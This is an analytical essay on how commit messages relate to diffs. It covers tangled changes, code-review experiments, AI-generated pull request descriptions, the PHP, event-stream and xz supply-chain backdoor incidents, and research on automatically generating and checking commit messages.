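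The fix made up only 25% of the lines, while tests made up 40% and documentation 14%. In production code, which excludes tests and examples, the fix made up 49% of the lines and documentation 22%.

Most of this mixing is harmless to someone reading the message. "Fix timeout on slow uploads" reasonably covers a test for the timeout, which developers generally consider good practice, but not a reorganized login page. In the production code, 7.8% of the commits contained some refactoring and 2.9% contained an unrelated improvement. These figures are much more relevant to the reader than the 75%.

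These figures are probably too low. Herbold and colleagues left out commits that fixed several bugs at once, which are among the clearest examples of tangling. Many refactorings and improvements may also be among the lines the participants couldn't agree on, and almost 30% of the commits had at least one such line in production code.

Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. From the cases in which one person voted against the other three, the researchers estimated that a participant mislabels a line of production code by accident with probability p = 0.09. The chance that exactly two of four people do so is

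6p²(1 − p)² ≈ 0.04,

which would leave about 5,800 of the 144,863 production lines without a majority of three. The actual number was 20,722. Most of the disputes concerned whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. People who had the exact diff in front of them still disagreed about its purpose, presumably because the answer depends partly on what the author was trying to do.

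Herbold and colleagues conclude that their results confirm several earlier estimates once they apply similar definitions. The confirmation is weak for Herzig and Zeller's estimate, because the comparable range in the new data, 12% to 35% of bugs, is wide enough to agree with many different estimates. The agreement with Mills and colleagues is more convincing. Using similar criteria, Herbold and colleagues found tangling in 39% to 48% of changes to Java files, within the earlier range of 32% to 50%. Kochhar and colleagues had found 28% with a similar definition and the same unit, so differences in method don't explain all of the disagreement between studies.

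### Labels that don't fit the change

Wrong labels are harder to count than missing reasons, because someone first has to establish what each change did. Many researchers rely on the message instead. They search for commits that mention a fix or a bug report, then assume that every line changed in them helped to fix the bug. Herbold and colleagues estimate that in research on predicting bugs, tangling, the mixing of a fix with unrelated changes in one commit, distorts the data on between 8% and 47% of bugs.

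Refactoring should be easier to check, since a code change only counts as refactoring if the program still does the same thing as before. The tool RefactoringMiner compares two versions of a program and looks for typical restructurings, without using the author's description. Herbold and colleagues used it to suggest labels and told participants to verify them. Of the 23,682 lines that the tool marked as refactoring, the participants agreed that 21.6% were actually part of a bug fix.

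Some of the errors occurred when a developer had moved a calculation into a variable, which normally only makes code easier to read. But if the calculation also advances a counter, doing it once and reusing the result, instead of doing it twice as before, leaves the counter with a different value. The edit looks like a refactoring but changes the program's behavior, and that change may have been the purpose of the fix.

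The researchers used version 1.0 of the tool, and its successor may do better. Software assigned the labels, so the result doesn't show how often human authors misuse the word "refactor". It does show that a label computed from the diff can also be wrong, so a reviewer who distrusts the author's label can't simply replace it with the tool's.

Commit messages for security fixes can also be true but incomplete. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) surveys 97 studies, 18 of which deal with identifying security patches. Some of these look for "silent" fixes, which repair a vulnerability without announcing it. A project may have a good reason for this, because a candid message could alert attackers before users have installed the update. But users and maintainers who rely on the message may not realize that the update is urgent.

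### What a history leaves out

Researchers who mine repositories see only the commit messages that remain after amending and squash merges, so they can miss misleading messages that authors corrected and accurate ones that a merge discarded.

While collecting their data, Islam and Zacchiroli took 84,435 commit IDs from public vulnerability records and looked them up in Software Heritage, a large archive of source code and its history. They couldn't find 3,675 of the commits, or 4.4%. Some may have disappeared when a project rewrote or deleted its history. Others were missing from the archive's available version, so the 4.4% is not an estimate of how often people rewrite public histories.

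They also discarded 29,367 commits, more than a third of those they found, because the messages were duplicates. Projects often apply the same fix to several versions of a program and copy the message each time. The surrounding code can differ between versions, so a message that was accurate for the first commit may not be accurate for the rest. A study can't detect such errors if it keeps only one copy of each message.

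Even a complete commit history wouldn't show whether an author meant to mislead anyone. An author who writes "Fix length check" may not know that the old check let attackers in, or may know and choose not to mention it. Researchers can sometimes compare a stated reason with a bug report, but they can't recover an unrecorded motive.

A bad message does not prove that a reader was misled. A colleague may have ignored the message and read the code, or asked the author. To find out, researchers have to observe people at work or run an experiment in which some participants receive a false description. Such studies are uncommon. Of the 97 studies that Islam and Zacchiroli surveyed, 89 mined repositories, and far fewer used controlled experiments or asked developers for their views.

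## How reviewers use the message and the diff

Researchers can study how people use a commit's message and diff by observing code review. When a developer proposes a change, colleagues read both before they let it into the project. Experimenters can vary what the reviewers see, plant errors in the code and count how many the reviewers find.

### From proposal to merge

Suppose our developer proposes to raise the retry limit. A reviewer reads her description, goes through the diff file by file and comments on particular lines. He might ask why she chose 5, or complain that her test covers only small files. She replies or corrects the code, and he looks again. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes this process on GitHub, where the developer makes corrections by adding commits to the same pull request, and the cycle can repeat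 until somebody merges it.

Review systems differ in how easily reviewers can correct the message and in whether the corrected text survives. When Linux kernel developers review a patch by email, they reply underneath the lines they object to, whether those are code or sentences in the description. The author then resends the whole patch. The text the maintainer finally accepts is normally the text the reviewers read.

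Gerrit, a web-based tool that the Android project uses, lists the commit message alongside the changed files, and reviewers can comment on individual lines of the message. To change the wording, the author amends the commit and uploads a new version. Reviewers can compare the two versions of the message as they would two versions of the code.

On GitHub, reviewers can comment on individual lines of the diff, but they can discuss the description only in the general conversation. The messages of the individual commits are on a separate tab, which is easy to skip. If the project uses squash merges, whoever merges the pull request can edit the final message after the reviewers have approved the code. A reviewer might persuade our developer to replace "Fix all upload timeouts" with "Fix uploads that fail at random", and a colleague might then merge the change as "Upload fixes".

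### What reviewers say they want

Reviewers want to know the reason for a change. Tao and colleagues surveyed Microsoft engineers and found that people examining a change most need to understand the reason for it, according to di Biase and colleagues. Tian and colleagues surveyed only 30 developers, nearly all of whom wanted commit messages to give the reason as well as a summary. All 30 had contributed more than ten commits to the projects under study, so they may have shared the same habits. They were also giving their opinion of messages in general, not reviewing code.

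Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, compared such opinions with what happened in practice. They collected published advice on pull request descriptions and identified eight recommended elements. They then asked 64 developers how important each element was, and used a language model to look for them in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects.

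In most pull requests, the developers valued a description of the change's purpose and an explanation of the code, partly because these preserve the reasoning for later. They considered a statement of the kind of feedback the author wanted important in fewer cases, but it was the best predictor of acceptance and of lively discussion. Our developer might write, "Please check whether five attempts could overload the server."

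This is a correlation, and authors who ask a precise question may simply be more experienced or better at working with others. Pirouzkhah and colleagues measured whether and how quickly projects accepted the changes, and how much discussion they caused, but not how many errors reviewers caught. A project can accept a pull request quickly because the description was clear or because nobody looked closely.

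The length of a description is an even poorer guide. In earlier research that Pirouzkhah and colleagues review, it was the strongest predictor of how long a pull request stayed open. Longer descriptions went with longer reviews, presumably because changes that need more explanation also take longer to check. Another study found that 34% of pull requests had no description at all, which leaves reviewers with the title, the commit messages and the diff.

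### Two effects of a description

A commit message can help a reviewer by directing attention to what matters. For example, a reviewer who reads in the message that the new retry limit is 5 can notice that the diff sets it to 50.

The message can also do harm. A reviewer who believes it and approves the change after only a glance at the code will miss the 50. Without it, he would have had to work out what the change did from the diff, and he might have questioned so large a number.

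Some evidence suggests that reviewers use descriptions to decide where to look. GitHub and Gerrit show files in alphabetical order by default. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from that order, often starting with large diffs, tests, or files connected to the description. This finding doesn't show whether they found more errors as a result.

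### Splitting a mixed change

An accurate message is easier to write and check if the change has only one purpose. Two experiments tested whether reviewers do better when someone splits a mixed change for them.

Tao and Kim gave 18 computer science students 12 mixed changes from open-source Java projects. Each student saw six of the changes as an ordinary list of files and the other six with related edits grouped together. The students answered questions about the changes, such as what problem an edit addressed or whether any edit broke the pattern of the rest. Their average score was 9.40 with the groups and 7.94 without them, a statistically significant difference. Grouping the edits didn't save time, as the students took about 41 minutes with the groups and 36 without them.

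Tao and Kim used only changes that their software had split the same way human judges did, so the result shows the benefit of a good split. A bad split might confuse reviewers. In some questions, Tao and Kim quoted the commit message and asked how the code achieved what it described. Students saw the same questions with either layout, so the experiment tested the grouping and not the message.

Di Biase and colleagues tested whether splitting a change helps reviewers find bugs. They asked 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students to review two changes to a simple arcade game. One gave an enemy new behavior, and the other moved code but was not meant to change what it did. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them as two separate pull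 requests.

| Outcome | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting the change had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in false alarms is significant. Reviewers of the separate pull requests didn't find more bugs, but they raised fewer false alarms, such as claiming that only one class used a method when several others did too. Screen recordings show that these reviewers more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together, which may be why they raised fewer.

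Even the result for false alarms is fragile. It rests on a difference of five comments, and the researchers chose not to correct for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for the three kinds of comment alone would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and the result's p-value of 0.03 would not meet it. Di Biase and colleagues also count a higher number of suggested improvements among the benefits of splitting, but with a p-value of 0.4 this difference could easily be chance. But 14 people per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the number of bugs found.

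The two experiments don't really contradict each other. Tao and Kim's students had to explain what the changes did, and grouping related edits makes that easier. To find a bug, a reviewer has to notice that a particular line is wrong, and the line is the same however the pull request is divided. Di Biase and colleagues also asked four questions about the purpose of the changes and found no difference between the groups, but the questions were simple, such as whether the changes affected the game's user interface.

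Both groups had the same description, essentially a title, so the experiment didn't test whether a better description would have helped. Participants with the mixed pull request found just under half of the planted bugs, and those with separate pull requests found about 40%. Only one of the 28 participants found the third bug.

### What steers a reviewer's attention

File order also affects reviewers' attention. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022), 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change with one bug planted in the first file and another in the last. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the files in one order or its reverse.

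The first bug was a contradiction between a comment, which said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, and the code below it, which gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. When the file containing it came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The second bug was a missing instruction that made the program apply the wrong shipping cost to orders from the UK. For this bug, 52% found it in the first file and 43% in the last, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

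Overall, 54 of the 106 participants missed the wrong discount, even though the correct rule was written a few lines above the code. The researchers had excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so these were relatively careful readers. Reviewers evidently don't reliably notice when a statement and the code disagree, even when both are on the same screen, and a pull request description is usually further from the code.

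Most participants thought that the position of the bugs hadn't affected them: 73% said so about the discount and 76% about the shipping cost. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which reviewers describe how they work. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) gives another, citing research in which reviewers looked at an author's profile, including the picture, more than they reported. Information from outside the diff also affected verdicts in an experiment the paper describes, where participants were more likely to reject the same code if they believed that a woman or an automated repair program had written it than if they believed that a man had.

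Project histories show a similar pattern. In pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of the changes. In 330,343 pull requests, Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%.

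It is less clear how much harm this does. Rahman and colleagues also found that the share of files developers later had to change to fix a bug rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and they had higher rates anyway, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with order. Files that had received comments were no less likely to need a fix later, but comments may still help, because complicated code probably attracts both comments and bugs.

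Written comments can direct attention too, since reviewers usually see what earlier reviewers wrote. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested with 85 developers whether a comment about one kind of bug leads reviewers to look for more of the same and overlook other kinds. The comment influenced the search only for some kinds of bug. It reminded reviewers of problems they would otherwise overlook, and it didn't make them less likely to find other kinds.

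This is the best experimental support here for the idea that text can direct reviewers without making them careless. However, reviewers may well respond differently to a description than to another reviewer's comment, because the comment points to a problem and encourages suspicion, while the description comes from an author who believes the change works and wants it accepted.

### Descriptions written by AI

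*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of using AI to write the descriptions. In 2023, GitHub gave a limited number of projects early access to Copilot for Pull Requests. An author could type a marker into the description, and OpenAI's GPT-4 would replace it with a summary of the changes, a list of them with links to the code, or a poem. The study compared 18,256 pull requests containing generated text with 54,188 that had none, nearly all from the same projects and months.

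Projects merged 84% of the pull requests with AI-written text and 71% of the others. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced review time by 19.3 hours on average and multiplied the odds of merging by 1.57. They describe the second figure as a 1.57 times higher likelihood, but it is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Among pull requests that were merged or closed, 76% of those without AI text were merged. Multiplying the odds by 1.57 would raise a 76% chance to about 83%.

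"Review time" means the time from opening a pull request to closing it, and nobody may be reading for most of that time. The medians were 12.2 hours with the tool and 16.1 without, a gap of only about 4 hours, so pull requests that stayed open for a long time probably had a large effect on the average.

The bigger problem is that authors chose when to use the tool. They may have used it for changes they had finished carefully, or for ones they expected to merge easily. The adjustment covers only what the researchers could measure. Their model also held constant the length of the description and the number of comments, which is awkward because the tool itself makes descriptions longer and comments are part of the review. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other factors and that early adopters may not be typical.

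If the tool did shorten reviews, reviewers may have understood the changes sooner because a clear summary showed them where to look, or they may have read the summary instead of the code. Both would lead to quicker reviews and more merges. The study didn't count the errors that reviewers missed, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Xiao and colleagues looked at how developers edited descriptions that contained AI text. In 77 of the 311 pull requests with such edits, the developer had added the purpose of the change, which the tool often couldn't infer. Some developers corrected mistakes, including the wrong name for a setting. One crossed out the entire summary and wrote, "Nope, you didn't get it this time". These developers clearly compared the text with their own knowledge of the change. A reviewer who didn't write the code would have had to find the same mistakes by reading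 the diff.

The newer work by Pirouzkhah and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because their pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, before such tools existed. It also uses a similar set of outcomes, so repeating it with current data still wouldn't show whether faster reviews were also worse.

### A test with false descriptions

Experimenters could separate the two effects by giving several groups of reviewers the same faulty diff with different descriptions. For example, the diff could set the retry limit to 50 instead of 5. One group gets no description, another reads "Raise upload retry limit", and a third reads "Raise upload retry limit from 3 to 5". The third group should catch the error most often if descriptions mainly direct reviewers' attention, because only its members know which number to expect, and least often if reviewers mainly rely on the description instead of reading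 the diff closely.

The experiments above varied how the edits were grouped, the order of the files or the comments of earlier reviewers, but none varied the description. Pirouzkhah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no one had empirically investigated how descriptions affect the effectiveness of review. The experiments on file order and earlier comments give only indirect support to the idea that a description directs reviewers' attention. It is plausible that reviewers read the description instead of the diff, but these experiments did not test that.

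The outcome would probably also depend on the kind of error. To catch the 50, a reviewer only has to compare two numbers. If the same commit also switched off a security check and the description didn't mention it, he would have to notice the extra lines himself and ask why they were there.

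## Incident reports in which the message hid the change

An attacker has good reason to write a misleading commit message. In three well-known incidents, someone put harmful code into widely used software, and the record was misleading in a different way each time. In the programming language PHP, the diff showed the harmful code, but the attacker described it in the message as a typo fix. In the JavaScript package event-stream, the diff showed only that the project now relied on another package, which contained the harmful code. In the compression software xz, part of the harmful code wasn't in the repository at all.

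### PHP: a backdoor presented as a typo fix

On 28 March 2021, a commit titled "[skip-ci] Fix typo" appeared in PHP's source code. Its description mentioned a minor typo and ended with a Signed-off-by line naming Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, who hadn't written it. The diff added a backdoor that would have let outsiders run their own commands on any server with that version of PHP. Around 80% of the websites that use server-side programming use PHP, according to Wordfence's *PHP Compromised* (2021).

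The attacker made little effort to disguise the code, and a programmer who read the added lines could see that they had nothing to do with spelling. In a comment, the attacker claimed that someone had sold the code to Zerodium, a company that buys unpublished security flaws. The company's chief executive denied any involvement.

The label "[skip-ci]" is a common instruction to automated testing software not to test a commit. So the message misdescribed the diff and also included an instruction to skip one of the checks on it. That instruction probably made no difference here, because ordinary tests check that known features still work and aren't designed to detect unknown ones.

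The server log and commit times in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) give a fairly exact timeline. An article on The Cyber Post puts the first comments two hours after the commit.

| Time on 28 March 2021 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:58 | The attacker pushes the first commit, under Lerdorf's name |
| About 06:00 | Other contributors begin to comment on the code |
| 09:16 | Nikita Popov, a leading PHP developer, reverts it |
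| 16:13 | The attacker restores the backdoor, under Popov's name |
| 17:53 | Another developer, Levi Morrison, reverts it again |

The first commit therefore stayed in place for about 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the second for about 1 hour and 40 minutes. According to DevStyleR, Popov said that developers found the first one "a couple of hours after it was made" during routine review and reverted it right away. That fits the times only if he meant soon after he heard about it, since more than three hours passed between the first comments and his revert.

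The Record's *Hackers backdoor PHP source code after internal repo hack* (2021) credits the discovery to Michael Voříšek, a Czech software engineer. WeLiveSecurity (2021) also names Markus Staab and Jake Birchall. In The Cyber Post's account, one contributor, presumably Staab, pointed out a typo in the new code, so he seems to have read it as an ordinary change. Voříšek then asked what the code did, and Birchall explained that it would run commands sent by a visitor.

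The second commit was titled `Revert "Revert "[skip-ci] Fix typo""`. The title accurately described the commit, which undid Popov's revert, and misled only because it repeated the first commit's false title. A program that compared the second message with the diff and the history would have found no contradiction.

### False names and a mistaken diagnosis

The false author names also misled the people investigating. Popov first revoked Lerdorf's access, assuming that someone had broken into his account. He later realized that revoking it made little sense, because anyone with permission to push to the repository could have entered Lerdorf's name.

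When the second commit appeared under his name, Nikita Popov searched the server's records for the account that had pushed it. He found no entry for either commit and concluded that the attacker had probably taken over the server itself. Popov's announcement (2021) gave this explanation, and news reports repeated it.

On 6 April, Popov withdrew his explanation that the server had been taken over. The server also accepted changes through a second, password-based route that he hadn't known about, and the log for that route contained both pushes. The attacker had logged in with the usernames of Lerdorf and Popov. The passwords may have come from a leaked user database, but nobody established how the attacker got them. In a 2024 discussion on PHP's mailing list, a contributor still described the incident as a takeover of the server.

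Git records a commit's claimed author but not who pushed it, so its history could not have settled the question. The investigators needed a separate log, and they first checked the wrong one.

### What PHP changed

Reading the diff was enough to catch this backdoor, but that happened only after the code had entered the main line of development. The backdoor did no known damage because that line was for PHP 8.1, which was not due until the end of the year. Popov told reporters that the code never reached a release.

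The project moved its main repository to GitHub, where members had to use two-factor authentication, a login that requires more than a password. It also reset all passwords and replaced an outdated method of storing them. According to PHP.Watch, it paused releases for two weeks.

Within hours of the announcement, developers suggested requiring signed commits, and Lerdorf agreed that the main repository could do so. Three years later it still didn't, according to a thread opened by Rethans (2024), in *[PHP-DEV] Requiring GPG Commit Signing*. One participant had assumed that it already did.

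Another asked what signatures would prevent, since an attacker who controls a developer's GitHub account can add a new key and sign with it. Tommins (2024) replied that signatures would at least narrow the search after an attack. If an attacker steals one key, the project can check only the commits signed with it, but if an account pushes unsigned commits under any name, the project has to check every commit. Most replies favored the rule, and Rethans said he would make a formal proposal.

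A third contributor was more concerned that PHP still allowed changes to the main branch without a second person's approval. Requiring approval addresses the false message more directly than requiring signatures does, because a signature only links "Fix typo" to a key, while a reviewer can see that the commit doesn't fix a typo.

### event-stream: harmful code in another package

In 2018, developers downloaded event-stream from the npm registry well over a million times a week. Many got it only because other packages they used depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and he handed over control when a stranger emailed him offering to maintain it.

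On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer released version 3.3.6, which relied on a little-known package called flatmap-stream. In the list of dependencies, the change was one line:

```
+"flatmap-stream": "^0.1.0"
```

The diff was accurate, and event-stream's own code contained nothing harmful. The harmful code was in flatmap-stream and was written to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet that had event-stream among its many dependencies.

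Ayrton Sparling made the original report in an issue he opened in event-stream's repository on 20 November 2018. He blamed the added dependency, though people often retell the incident as the story of a maintainer who put a bitcoin stealer into event-stream itself. Sparling wrongly took the target to be another JavaScript package, and others identified Copay several days later.

He also thought that the harmful code had entered flatmap-stream at almost the same time as event-stream began to use it. Later timelines, based on npm's publication dates, put the harmful version, 0.1.1, on 5 October, 26 days after the release of event-stream 3.3.6. So a careful reviewer who followed the new dependency on 9 September would have found only version 0.1.0, which was apparently harmless. The caret in "^0.1.0" lets npm install later compatible versions, so new installations could pick up 0.1.1 without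 another commit to event-stream.

Following dependencies would therefore have helped only if someone repeated the check whenever one of them changed. Many projects keep a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package they install. With a lockfile, the update would at least have produced a diff, with 0.1.0 replaced by 0.1.1. But a reviewer would have had to open the new version to learn what had changed in the code. By most accounts, the harmful code was missing from flatmap-stream's public source repository, so she would also have had to inspect the package on npm.

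The attack was discovered because the harmful code triggered a warning about an outdated function. Users of a development tool that depended on event-stream saw the warning, and Sparling traced it to flatmap-stream. By then the harmful version had been available for 46 days. npm removed it on 26 November, along with event-stream 3.3.6, and Copay's developers released a clean version and told users to move their money to new wallets. Two-factor authentication wouldn't have stopped the attack, because Tarr had given the new maintainer permission to publish.

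### xz: a release that didn't match the repository

Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a program and library for compressing files. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending changes in 2021, gained the trust of the main developer, Lasse Collin, and became a co-maintainer who could publish releases.

Like many older projects, xz published each release as an archive of source files, and Linux distributors generally built xz from that archive rather than from the Git repository. The two normally differ a little because release archives often contain generated build scripts that developers commonly leave out of the repository. The archives include these scripts so that users don't need the tools to generate them.

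The archives of xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, published in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could give an attacker access to some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reported it to a public security mailing list on 29 March. He found that an altered build script, which the backdoor needed, existed only in the archives. Building xz from the repository would therefore not have activated the backdoor, and no diff between commits would have shown the script.

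The rest was in the repository, inside binary files that were described in the commits as test data. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so these looked normal, and reviewers had no readable diff to check. When Jia Tan replaced two of the files in March, he wrote in the commit message that the originals contained random data from his own computer and that the new ones would be easier for others to reproduce. This reason was plausible but evidently false, and the message would still pass Tian and colleagues' test for a good message because it gives both what changed and why.

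Someone could have caught the altered script by generating a release archive from the matching commit and comparing it with the published one. They would have had to distinguish the script from harmless generated files, some of which can differ between computers that have different versions of the same tool. A more common check, compiling the same source twice and comparing the resulting programs, would have missed the backdoor if both builds started from the published archive, because both would have contained it.

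Signatures didn't help either, because Jia Tan signed the archives himself and the signatures were valid. A participant in the PHP discussion, which began four days after Freund's report, acknowledged that signed commits would not prevent such an attack.

Freund found the xz backdoor by accident. He was measuring the speed of a database and noticed that remote logins to his machine used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual. This was 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. The affected versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux systems, whose maintainers quickly went back to older versions of xz. Collin removed the backdoor and released version 5.6.2 in May.

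### How such cases come to light

These incidents show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. We know about them because somebody noticed, and the attackers' mistakes made that easier. The PHP attacker left a comment that revealed the backdoor, and the other two attacks caused a warning and a delay. A more careful attacker might have avoided these mistakes.

The Cyber Post points out that the person who broke into PHP's repository had enough access to introduce a subtler flaw, perhaps in the name of a less prominent developer. Such a change could have looked like an ordinary programming error. Even if a reviewer had later found and fixed it, the project might have recorded it as a bug rather than an attack.

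The times to discovery have the same problem. Discovery took hours for PHP and more than a month for event-stream and xz. That would make sense if a readable diff is easier to check than a dependency or a release archive, but three cases are too few to establish this, and the comparison leaves out attacks that nobody has found yet.

To estimate how common false commit messages are, researchers would have to sample commits regardless of whether anyone had complained about them, and compare each message with its diff. This method would still miss most of what happened in event-stream and xz, where the harmful code, or the script that activated it, was outside the diff.

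## How well software writes, checks and splits commits

Comparing thousands of commit messages with their diffs by hand would take too long, so researchers have tried to automate it. Software can also write commit messages and split a tangled commit into smaller ones. Knowing what a change was for helps with all three tasks, but the diff often doesn't show this.

### From templates to language models

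*On Automatically Generating Commit Messages via Summarization of Source Code Changes* (Cortés-Coy, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2014) presented ChangeScribe, a program that writes commit messages for Java code. It compares two versions of a project and inserts the names of the changed parts into template sentences to produce messages such as "Rename buckets method with getBuckets". For our developer's commit, a program of this kind might write "Change MAX_RETRIES from 3 to 5". ChangeScribe also sorts the changed functions by role and sometimes infers a purpose. If many are empty, for example, it reports that someone is planning a new feature.

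Twenty-three developers compared messages generated by ChangeScribe with the originals for 50 commits from six projects. They found nothing missing from 60% of the generated messages, compared with 21% of the originals. But the generated messages averaged 43 lines, compared with five for the originals. Only 25% of them were free of unnecessary information, compared with 86% of the originals. The developers still preferred the generated message in 62% of cases for large commits and 54% for small ones. They had only the diff to judge by, so they couldn't have noticed if a message left out a reason that only the author knew. ChangeScribe puts its text in an editable box so that the author can add that reason.

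Later systems learned from existing commits. CommitGen treated the task as translation from diffs into English. NNGen found the past commit with the most similar diff and reused its message. RACE also found a similar commit, but gave it to a neural network as an example.

Researchers usually graded these systems by how closely their messages matched the ones developers had written. BLEU, a standard score, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share, so it is a poor test of accuracy. If a developer wrote "Fix timeout on slow uploads", the incorrect message "Fix timeout on slow downloads" would score well. "Raise retry limit from 3 to 5" would score badly even if it described the same change correctly, because it shares no words with the developer's message.

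In *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 scored no better than RACE on a widely used collection of commits. When they read a sample, they saw that many of the developers' own messages lacked a summary or a reason, and that GPT-3.5 did better on both counts. On a new test set where every original message had both, GPT-3.5's BLEU score was 31% higher than RACE's. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers also found that language models wrote more about what had changed than about why, because they saw little besides the diff. Newer models have the same problem if they see only the diff.

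Much recent work therefore gives the model more information. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the issue report behind each change, which describes a bug or requests a feature. They used 47,664 commits from 49 Apache projects, leaving out those where the issue's title was nearly the same as the message, since a model could have copied it. On average, the issue text raised BLEU, which compares exact words, by 24% and a score that compares meaning by 9%. Adding a similar past commit raised BLEU by a further 29% but the meaning score by less than 3%, so the past commit probably helped mostly with the project's usual phrasing.

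People who rated messages for 50 of the commits found that the issue text made the messages clearer, generally more complete and no less correct. However, many commits have no usable issue report. Ren and colleagues kept only 19% of their initial 249,830 commits after filtering. Earlier research that Xue and colleagues cite found no linked issue for 62.9% of commits.

A description of what the surrounding code does can also help. *CAMGen* (Xiong and Chen, 2026) gave models such descriptions along with related code and past messages, and human raters found the resulting explanations of why a change was made and what it affects clearer. But extra material can mislead a model. In some failures that *CoRaCMG* (2025) describes, the model copied an old issue number or variable name from the example commit into the new message.

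Language models also invent things. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) measured this in a related task, answering programmers' questions about code. On average, the models invented information in their answers to 58.3% of the questions. Even o3, one of the best performers overall, did so in 10 of its 15 answers. The rate for commit messages could be quite different, because a diff contains most of the facts a summary needs. But it usually doesn't contain the reason for the change, so a model has to guess it.

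### Why the diff limits what a message can explain

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Let W be the developer's reason, D the diff and M the message. H(W) is a reader's uncertainty about the reason before seeing anything, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. H(W|D) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the diff. The difference between them,

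I(W;D) = H(W) − H(W|D),

is the mutual information, which measures how much the diff reveals about the reason. If the reason leads to the diff, and software computes the message from the diff alone, then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

In other words, the message can't carry more information about the reason than the diff does. To see why, we can write what the diff and the message together reveal in two ways:

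I(W;D) + I(W;M|D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D|M).

The term I(W;M|D) is the information the message adds about the reason for someone who already has the diff. It is zero because the message depends only on the diff and perhaps on random choices unrelated to the reason. The term I(W;D|M), what the diff adds for someone who already has the message, can't be negative. So I(W;M) is at most I(W;D).

Suppose our developer could have had any of eight equally likely reasons for making a commit, so that H(W) = 3 bits, and that these reasons lead to four different diffs, with two reasons behind each. For example, she would raise the retry limit from 3 to 5 if customers had complained about timeouts, or if she wanted to hide a server fault before a demonstration. The diff narrows eight reasons to two, so H(W|D) = 1 and I(W;D) = 2. A program given only the diff cannot supply the missing bit, so if it writes "to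 fix timeouts on slow connections", it will be wrong half the time.

A program can still guess well when one reason is much more common than the other. If 90% of such changes follow complaints, a program that always gives that reason will be right 90% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty for this diff is only about 0.47 bits. Language models are often good at this because they have learned from enormous numbers of commits. But they have learned which reasons are typical, so they would write the same sentence even for the developer with the demonstration.

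Some diffs do reveal the reason. If the developer had added a code comment saying that slow connections need more attempts, the diff would include it and a program could repeat it. Other changes depend on decisions made elsewhere. *CoRaCMG* attributes some failures to an "inherent information deficit" in the diff, and its examples are plans to retire a feature and changes to business rules.

One way to handle the limit is to treat the first reason as provisional. The system in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) first infers the most plausible reason from the diff. It then uses the message to search for issue reports that may have led to the commit, and refines the message with what it finds.

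A writer that also sees an issue report, or the session in which an agent made the change, isn't subject to the original bound. If S is this extra source, the limit becomes I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D,S), which may be much higher. But readers can't check the added claims against the diff. Suppose a customer reports that uploads fail on hotel Wi-Fi, and the commit message repeats this. The diff would be the same two lines if nobody had complained, so a careful reader has to open the issue report. Even then, the report may belong to a different change, or the customer may have been wrong about the cause.

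Software can show where it found the reason for a change. The method in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) picks out the sentences in a project's records that support each part of the reason, then writes a summary. A reader can trace the summary back to those sentences, although the sentences may be wrong.

### Checking messages against diffs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, tested whether language models can detect when a commit message doesn't match its diff. They started with 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify the messages in seven ways. The table shows how each way would change the message "Raise upload retry limit to fix timeouts on slow connections". The last column gives the average result across six models.

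| What the false message gets wrong | Example | Messages in the test | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | "Raise retry limit in login.py" | 189 | 73% |
| Component | "Raise payment retry limit" | 5,242 | 69% |
| Adds a change that didn't happen | "Raise upload retry limit and add progress bar" | 4,140 | 66% |
| Operation | "Remove upload retry limit" | 6,856 | 66% |
| Leaves out a significant change | "Raise upload retry limit", when the commit also turns off a security check | 176 | 64% |
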